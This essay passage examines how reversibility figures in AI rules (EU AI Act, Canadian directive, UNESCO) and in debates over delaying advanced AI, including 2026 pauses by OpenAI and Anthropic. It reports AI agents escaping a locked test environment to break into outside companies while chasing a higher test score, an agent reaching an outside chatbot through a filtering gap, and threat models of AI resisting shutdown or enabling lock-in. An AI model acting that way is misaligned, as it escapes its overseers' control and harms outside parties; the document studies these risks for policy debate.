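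The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. It did not change the wording of Articles 7 and 14, but it allows the Commission to limit several requirements, including those in Article 14, for some products covered by other safety laws if those laws protect people at least as well.

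The delay may have lasting effects. The 2024 Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. If the exemption moves with the new dates, companies will have another sixteen months to sell systems for listed uses that never have to meet the requirement for a stop button.

Authorities can also stop a system themselves. The European Union gave its AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI, sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can restrict sales of these systems or order their withdrawal or recall. Such an order would be far less effective against an open-weight model than against a hosted one.

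Irreversibility also appears in the Act's definition of a serious incident, which providers of high-risk systems have to report. One kind is a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The definition doesn't require irreversibility for the other kinds, which include deaths and serious damage to property.

The word "and" makes this condition strict, as it does in the French Environment Charter. Suppose an AI system cuts off a city's electricity for two days and engineers then restore it fully. The disruption would be serious but, on a literal reading of the condition, not irreversible. The provider would have to report it only if it also caused another kind of serious incident, such as a death. European authorities could therefore miss a warning about a fault that might do permanent damage next time.

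The deadline makes the condition even harder to apply. A provider has to report an irreversible disruption within two days of learning of it, but engineers may need weeks to find out whether they can repair a damaged power station. The deadline is ten days for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents. The provider can submit an incomplete report first, so the safest course is to report any serious disruption and correct the report later. If the definition covered disruptions that are serious "or" irreversible, providers would have to report every serious disruption, although authorities would then have more reports to read.

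### Systemic risks and final human decisions

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. The most capable models can pose what the Act calls systemic risks, which have large effects across the EU and can spread widely as other companies build on these models. Developers can show they comply with these rules by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025.

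The code lists difficulty of reversal among the features of systemic risk. A risk has this feature if, once it materialises, it causes changes that are permanent or would take extraordinary effort or resources to repair. This is only a contributing feature, as is the speed at which a risk can materialise, so it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a risk to be systemic.

Developers who sign the code must always assess four well-known risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They use the list of features to identify further risks, so reversibility matters more for risks that fewer people have studied. For example, if doctors in many countries lost skills because they relied on the same model, hospitals might need years to retrain them. A developer could cite the slow recovery as a reason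 to assess this risk, but the risk would also have to meet the code's essential conditions, such as a link to the model's most advanced capabilities.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in 2021, calls for "final human determination" when a decision could have effects that are irreversible or difficult to reverse, or may involve life and death. The recommendation is not legally binding, but its condition is broader than most of the others because it does not require an irreversible effect to also be serious.

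Canada's directive can allow a system to make decisions with irreversible effects without a person, which UNESCO advises against. A project that scores 80 of the 169 points is in Level II, where this is allowed, even if the department has answered that the project's effects are irreversible. To follow UNESCO's advice, Canada could require a person to make the final decision whenever a department answers "difficult to reverse" or "irreversible", whatever the total score. Some officials would then have to review decisions with trivial effects, such as the refused filming permit, so the rule might need an exception for those.

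Having a person make the decision does not make its effects more reversible. It helps if the person has the time and information to notice a mistake, but waiting for the person to decide can also do harm, as in the hospital example. The hospital's managers could still reasonably claim to follow UNESCO's advice if they had decided beforehand exactly when the agent may wipe a server.

### How the rules compare

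| Rule | What may be reversible | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian directive | The effects of an administrative decision | The department that wants to use the system | A few points towards a level of safeguards |
| AI Act, Article 7 | An outcome involving an AI system | The European Commission | One of eleven reasons for listing a use as high-risk, or for removing it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system's output | The person overseeing the system | That person can override the output or stop the system |
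| AI Act, serious incidents | A disruption of critical infrastructure | At first, the provider | A report within two days |
| EU code of practice | The changes that a risk would cause | The model's developer, under the AI Office's supervision | A reason to assess the risk as systemic |
| UNESCO recommendation | The effects of a decision | Not specified | A person makes the final decision |

Under several of these rules, the organisation that wants to use or sell the system judges reversibility first. It usually knows the system best, but it has an interest in a favourable answer. The Canadian directive partly corrects for this by requiring departments to publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least see a weak explanation like the one about the backlog.

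Most of the rules cover single decisions, outputs or incidents, and none directly requires anyone to judge whether a whole deployment could be reversed. The tax authority that automates its offices one by one could call each step reversible, on the grounds that officials can correct any wrong tax bill, even while losing the officials who can do this.

The Canadian questionnaire comes closest to covering this problem. Since 2025 it has included a question on whether a department has a non-automated alternative ready in case the system is unavailable for a long time. To answer honestly, a department has to consider whether enough of its staff can still do the work. But the 2024 draft dropped the directive's separate requirement for continuity plans for higher-impact systems. A written plan is also weaker evidence than a test in which officials process real cases for a week without the system.

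No public evidence shows that reversibility has changed a decision under any of these rules. Article 7 does not apply until December 2027, so the Commission has not yet had to use its reversibility criterion. Developers publish only part of their risk assessments under the code, and UNESCO's recommendation lets each country decide how to apply it. The employment insurance assessment suggests that the answer about reversibility could change a project's level, but it does not show that any department has redesigned or abandoned a system because its effects were hard to reverse.

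Canada could easily produce better evidence by publishing both versions of each assessment. Departments complete the first when they start designing a system and the second before they begin using it, but according to the guide, they should publish the second as the final result. With both versions, researchers could look for projects whose answer improved from "difficult to reverse" to "reversible", and check whether the department had changed the system or only the answer.

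## Whether delaying advanced AI is the reversible choice

The Canadian and European rules apply to AI systems that somebody already wants to use or sell. Some researchers and company leaders think governments face an earlier decision, which is whether to let anyone build much more capable systems yet. Those who favour waiting often appeal to reversibility. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

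1. Building AI far more capable than today's could have permanent results.
2. People can end a delay at any time.
3. They will learn something useful while it lasts.
4. The cost of the delay is bounded.
5. People should therefore delay.

The fourth premise is too weak, because a bounded loss from delay can still be larger than the benefit of waiting. The conclusion also requires the loss from delay to be smaller than the expected loss that delay prevents. If a year's delay lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%, the delay would be worth at most a hundredth of what the catastrophe would destroy.

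### A permanent loss of potential

The first premise draws on the concept of existential risk. Bostrom defined this in 2013 as a risk of the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition to a risk of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, but it was not an existential disaster in this sense because the population recovered within a few centuries. Besides extinction, Ord counts a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover and a dystopia they can never leave.

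How much a delay matters compared with an existential catastrophe depends on whose interests count. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a utilitarian who cares equally about all future people should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Stars will shine for billions of years, so even that delay would use up only a small part of the time available. In a 2013 paper, he also argued, without relying on utilitarianism, that people may be badly mistaken about what is worth achieving and so should protect their ability to find out and change course.

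AI could cause a permanent loss in two main ways. People might lose control of a system that pursues its own goals and can prevent them from shutting it down, or a small group might use obedient AI to seize power permanently. Better methods of controlling AI reduce the first danger but could increase the second.

Most of the evidence for the first danger consists of arguments, expert opinion and much smaller incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The incident shows that a leading company can temporarily lose control of its agents, but it is much weaker evidence that people could lose control permanently, since OpenAI regained it.

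### Could AI fix values in place?

Writers on the distant future use "lock-in" to mean something stronger than dependence on a technology. *What is lock-in* quotes one definition in which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably persist for a very long time. The property could be a set of values or a particular group's hold on power.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental work a person can, would make this kind of lock-in feasible. An institution that wanted to preserve its values would have to do three things:

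- **Preserve information.** It could store a detailed record of its values digitally, keep many copies and correct any errors by comparing them.
- **Carry out its intentions.** AI systems would apply those values to new situations, and the institution could check later systems against the originals.
- **Prevent disruption.** AI systems would also run its defences, so it would not depend on soldiers or officials who might change sides.

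Past regimes have ended through foreign intervention, the ageing and death of their rulers, social or technological change that favoured new values, and rebellion. An institution run by AI might avoid all of these. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

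Holden Karnofsky had already relied on a similar claim in a series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of the series and admitted that no in-depth technical report supported it. "AGI and Lock-in" supplied much of the missing detail, but it argues only that lock-in is feasible and treats its likelihood as a separate question. Its argument also depends on AI systems that stay faithful to their instructions over enormous periods, which nobody knows how to build. If several powers each had advanced AI, they might also prevent lock-in by repeatedly disrupting one another's plans.

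Defenders of the first premise can reply that the premise is only that AI *could* have permanent results. A regime that lasted 300 years would also be irreversible for everyone who lived under it. But if the feared loss is 300 years of bad government rather than the whole future, the drawbacks of a delay matter much more by comparison.

### Ending a delay and undoing its effects

Scientists have ended a voluntary delay before. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume. The scientists who had paused their work wanted to resume it, and they still had their laboratories and staff.

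President Carter postponed commercial nuclear reprocessing in the United States in 1977. President Reagan lifted the postponement in 1981, but commercial reprocessing did not return in the following decades. Companies doubted that it would be profitable, and another president might have stopped it again. A government can therefore lift a restriction quickly without reviving the activity it stopped.

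A long halt to AI training could also end too abruptly. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every six months, and a treaty forbids larger runs for three years without limiting chip production. When the treaty ends, companies could train a model with 64 times as much computing power as the treaty had allowed. They would skip the intermediate models that might have revealed problems, much as an abrupt end to solar geoengineering would release years of masked warming at once. Governments could avoid this by raising the limit in steps, but they would then have to keep some restrictions after the halt.

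The second premise also has a drawback for people who want a delay. If a company can end its own delay at any time, it can do so before anyone has fixed the problem that justified the delay. Making the delay harder to end would protect against this but would also make a mistaken delay last longer.

### What people could learn by waiting

Developers can learn a lot without training a more capable model. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring when it postponed training its next model in late 2026, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number does not show how serious the issues were, but attackers could have exploited some of them while the company was busy with other work.

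Other faults appear only once a model exists. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Researchers could have guessed beforehand that persistence might cause trouble, but they had to train the model to find out how much. This is similar to Gans's objection that some harms come to light only through use, except that here the problem came to light in the laboratory.

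In a 2026 paper, Bostrom finds that under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would spend the pause studying the actual system they were worried about.

This plan works only if the system is safe to keep in the laboratory. The agents that broke into other companies in July were taking part in an internal test, so a pause before deployment would have come too late to stop them. The danger also increases if companies use an unreleased model to build the next one. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks companies may need to slow down as AI takes over more research and monitoring becomes less reliable. If monitoring does get worse as models improve,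 researchers will learn more from pausing while they can still understand what their systems are doing.

### Deaths during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI would eventually cure most diseases, some of those who die during a delay would otherwise have lived, and their deaths are as irreversible as any harm the delay is meant to prevent. If AI would have prevented one death in ten, a 60-day delay would result in about a million more deaths.

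Bostrom's 2026 paper asks what timing would be best for people who are already alive. Its simplest calculation assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years if it did not kill them. If *p* is the probability that it kills everyone, building it increases their life expectancy whenever

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *p* below about 97%. Bostrom makes the same point in his remark that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*), which reverses the warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that everyone dies if anyone builds it.

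The calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but it could also be built later. Suppose the risk of launching today is 20% and would fall with more safety research. Suppose also that everyone who survives the launch gains a very long life, and that until then 0.75% of people die each year, roughly the current rate. The table gives the chance that an average person alive today is still alive after the launch.

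| When people launch | Risk at that time | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 80% |
| After a year of slow safety progress | 19.8% | 79.6% |
| After a year of moderate progress | 18% | 81.4% |
| After a year of fast progress | 10% | 89.3% |

In this example, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Therefore, even someone who cares only about people now alive and accepts very optimistic assumptions about medicine should prefer a delay if safety research is productive.

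How much a delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worth accepting differs from person to person. An 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying within the year should accept a one-year delay only if it lowers the risk from 20% to about 11% or less. A healthy 20-year-old should accept it for a reduction of about a tenth of a percentage point. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to people who are worse off favours an earlier launch. In a reply to readers, he adds that concern for one's children favours a later launch, other things being equal, and concern for one's parents favours an earlier one.

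The arithmetic behind the 97% figure would also approve a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people at random, provided that the rest lived for 1,400 years. Very few people would accept that, which suggests that adding up expected years of life leaves out something important. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls the paper's support for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

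Bostrom deliberately sets aside the aim of minimising existential risk in the paper, and states that judging the best timing overall would require considering other factors too. Setting that aim aside explains much of the contrast with the 2003 argument, which counted everyone who might ever live. The disagreement over whether a delay would do little harm is therefore partly about whether to count people who do not yet exist.

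A delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs such dangers against the risk of deploying AGI, and its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe each year, and that AGI would end them. Waiting is better if another year of research lowers the risk from AGI by a full percentage point, but once a year of research lowers it by only 0.1 points, more waiting increases the total risk, even if launching AGI still carries a risk of several per cent. The author adds that selfish actors should be willing to take even greater risks.

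### The dispute over slower development in 2026

The harm from waiting can be much harder to bound when a developer has rivals. If a careful developer waits while a reckless one continues, the reckless one may build the dangerous system first or gain a lasting lead. For anyone who accepts the first premise, a one-sided delay could do harm as permanent as the harm it was meant to prevent. Unless the rivals wait too, the objection that precaution can forbid every option at once applies again.

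Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both prefer slowing down together to racing. But each continues, because continuing can give it a lead if its rival slows down and keeps it from falling behind if its rival doesn't. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff at a September 2026 meeting about the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors, but agreement may be hard to reach.

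The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published on 28 July, tried to make coordination possible. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) describes it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

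The open letter from frontier lab employees is easier to defend than a delay because it asks governments to develop the ability to stop AI development without yet using it. Developing ways to monitor other countries' data centres would cost money but would not postpone any medicine. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that this work has to come first because without it companies and governments will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods. Governments could, however, use the same tools to slow development for bad reasons.

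In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. But he also thinks companies have to slow down during the most dangerous part of AI's development. He outlines a law that would require companies at or near the frontier to assess risks before training, accept outside testing and evaluators, and stop at certain levels of capability unless their safety had improved to match.

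The most novel part of Amodei's plan is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. He proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that AI has not reached recursive self-improvement, although the company's engineers already ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025.

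The cost of this wait would change as AI improved. If the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the older models do, a wait of *w* days gives up

*w* × (*r* − 1)

days of progress at the older pace. With a wait of 75 days and a model that speeds research up by 20%, the company gives up 15 days. If the model makes research ten times as fast, it gives up 675. The rule would therefore be cheap while AI contributed little, and would slow companies much more once AI was doing most of the work. That suits its purpose, but it also means that companies would have the strongest reason to break the rule just when it mattered most.

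Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen it. It also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its safety work has not progressed enough. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports Amodei's estimate that American companies rarely lead China by more than six to twelve months. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within that lead, but several might not unless Chinese companies also waited.

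Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's plan for pacing AI development much too weak. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car rather than slow down a little. He assumes that, once self-improvement takes off, AI needs six more generations to reach a decisive level. Six waits of 14 days would then add only 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. Neither is enough if people need years to learn how to control such systems. Amodei's main answer is that somebody else would continue development if Anthropic stopped, which is a reason to seek an international agreement as well as a reason to continue.

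Others object that the plan would restrict too much. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. In September Trump had already ruled out "putting on brakes" because the United States was ahead of China.

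Anthropic could benefit from such a law. It is already among the leaders, and it can afford auditors and security measures whose cost might ruin a smaller competitor. But the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so Anthropic would bear the cost from the start, and a small company would bear it only if it caught up. A company's interest in a rule also does not show that the rule is wrong. The charge still matters for the second premise. If leading companies profit from a restriction, they will defend it after the reasons for it no longer hold, as Collingridge observed of constituencies that grow up around a technology.

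Congress could reduce this danger by making the restriction expire after, say, two years unless renewed. Companies that wanted to keep the restriction would then have to justify it again. But a necessary restriction would also lapse if Congress failed to agree on renewing it, so an expiry date suits cases where ending the delay too late would be worse than ending it too early.

### OpenAI's pause in September

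In one example of a delay that ended, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September 2026 until 1 October. The pause began the day one of its research agents used a gap in the filtering of network traffic to reach an outside chatbot from a restricted test environment. 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that an automated monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI had also stopped training after the July break-ins, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes another slowdown in August.

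When OpenAI paused training of its latest models, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). During the pause, the company proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI later reported that when it resumed, it trained its frontier models without live internet access.

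OpenAI's pause is good evidence that a company can stop training its best models and start again within eleven days. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running, so customers lost little beyond some delay to future models. OpenAI also used the pause to change its safeguards. Yet even this short pause was not fully reversible, because OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the incident happened.

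But the case does not show that governments could end a long delay as easily. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to resume, needed nobody else's permission, and still had its teams, computers and customers. A government that had halted the whole industry for five years would have to deal with scattered teams, companies that had moved abroad and groups that had come to rely on the restriction.

The episode also does not show that the pause ended at the right time. OpenAI set the condition for resuming and judged whether it had met that condition. An outside body with access to the evidence could have checked that judgment and made a mistaken restart less likely. The absence of a catastrophe since 1 October is weak evidence about a risk that might be small in any given month. Because the pause was so short, it also provides almost no evidence about whether rivals would take advantage of a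 longer one.

### Pauses, long halts and bans

The second and fourth premises are much easier to defend for some delays than for others. A short conditional pause ends on a set date or when someone determines that the developer has met certain requirements. A long halt stops more capable models for years. A ban has no planned end, although the authorities that imposed it can repeal it.

| | Short conditional pause | Long halt | Ban |
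|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI's eleven days, or a wait of 60 to 90 days | A five-year limit on the size of training runs | A treaty against building superintelligence |
| How it ends | The developer or a regulator confirms that the conditions are met | Governments let the limit expire or raise it | Governments repeal the treaty or leave it |
| What developers may not recover | Some weeks of their lead, and abandoned work | Teams, investors and customers | Much of the industry's practical knowledge |
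| What patients may not recover | Probably little, unless the pauses add up | Lives that earlier treatments would have saved | The same, for as long as the ban lasts |

A ban can be hard to reverse even if it includes conditions for lifting it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Scientists might never agree, particularly if the prohibition prevented the experiments that could persuade them. Supporters can reply that a system should not exist if nobody can show that it is safe. This position is coherent, but it justifies the ban by the size of the possible harm rather than by the claim that the delay is temporary.

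Ord thinks that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China are both possible, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Either country could end the ban alone by leaving the treaty, and the other would then probably race to catch up. Ending the ban together and gradually would be much harder. They could make a later restart safer by agreeing in advance on how quickly the limits would rise.

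The way governments enforce a ban also affects how reversible it is. If inspectors monitor large data centres, governments can withdraw them. If governments dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, companies might need many years to rebuild them, but the loss of those factories would also make it harder for one country to break out of the treaty in secret. A permanent global authority with the power to search any computer could, in the wrong hands, become one of the institutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe and help cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent.
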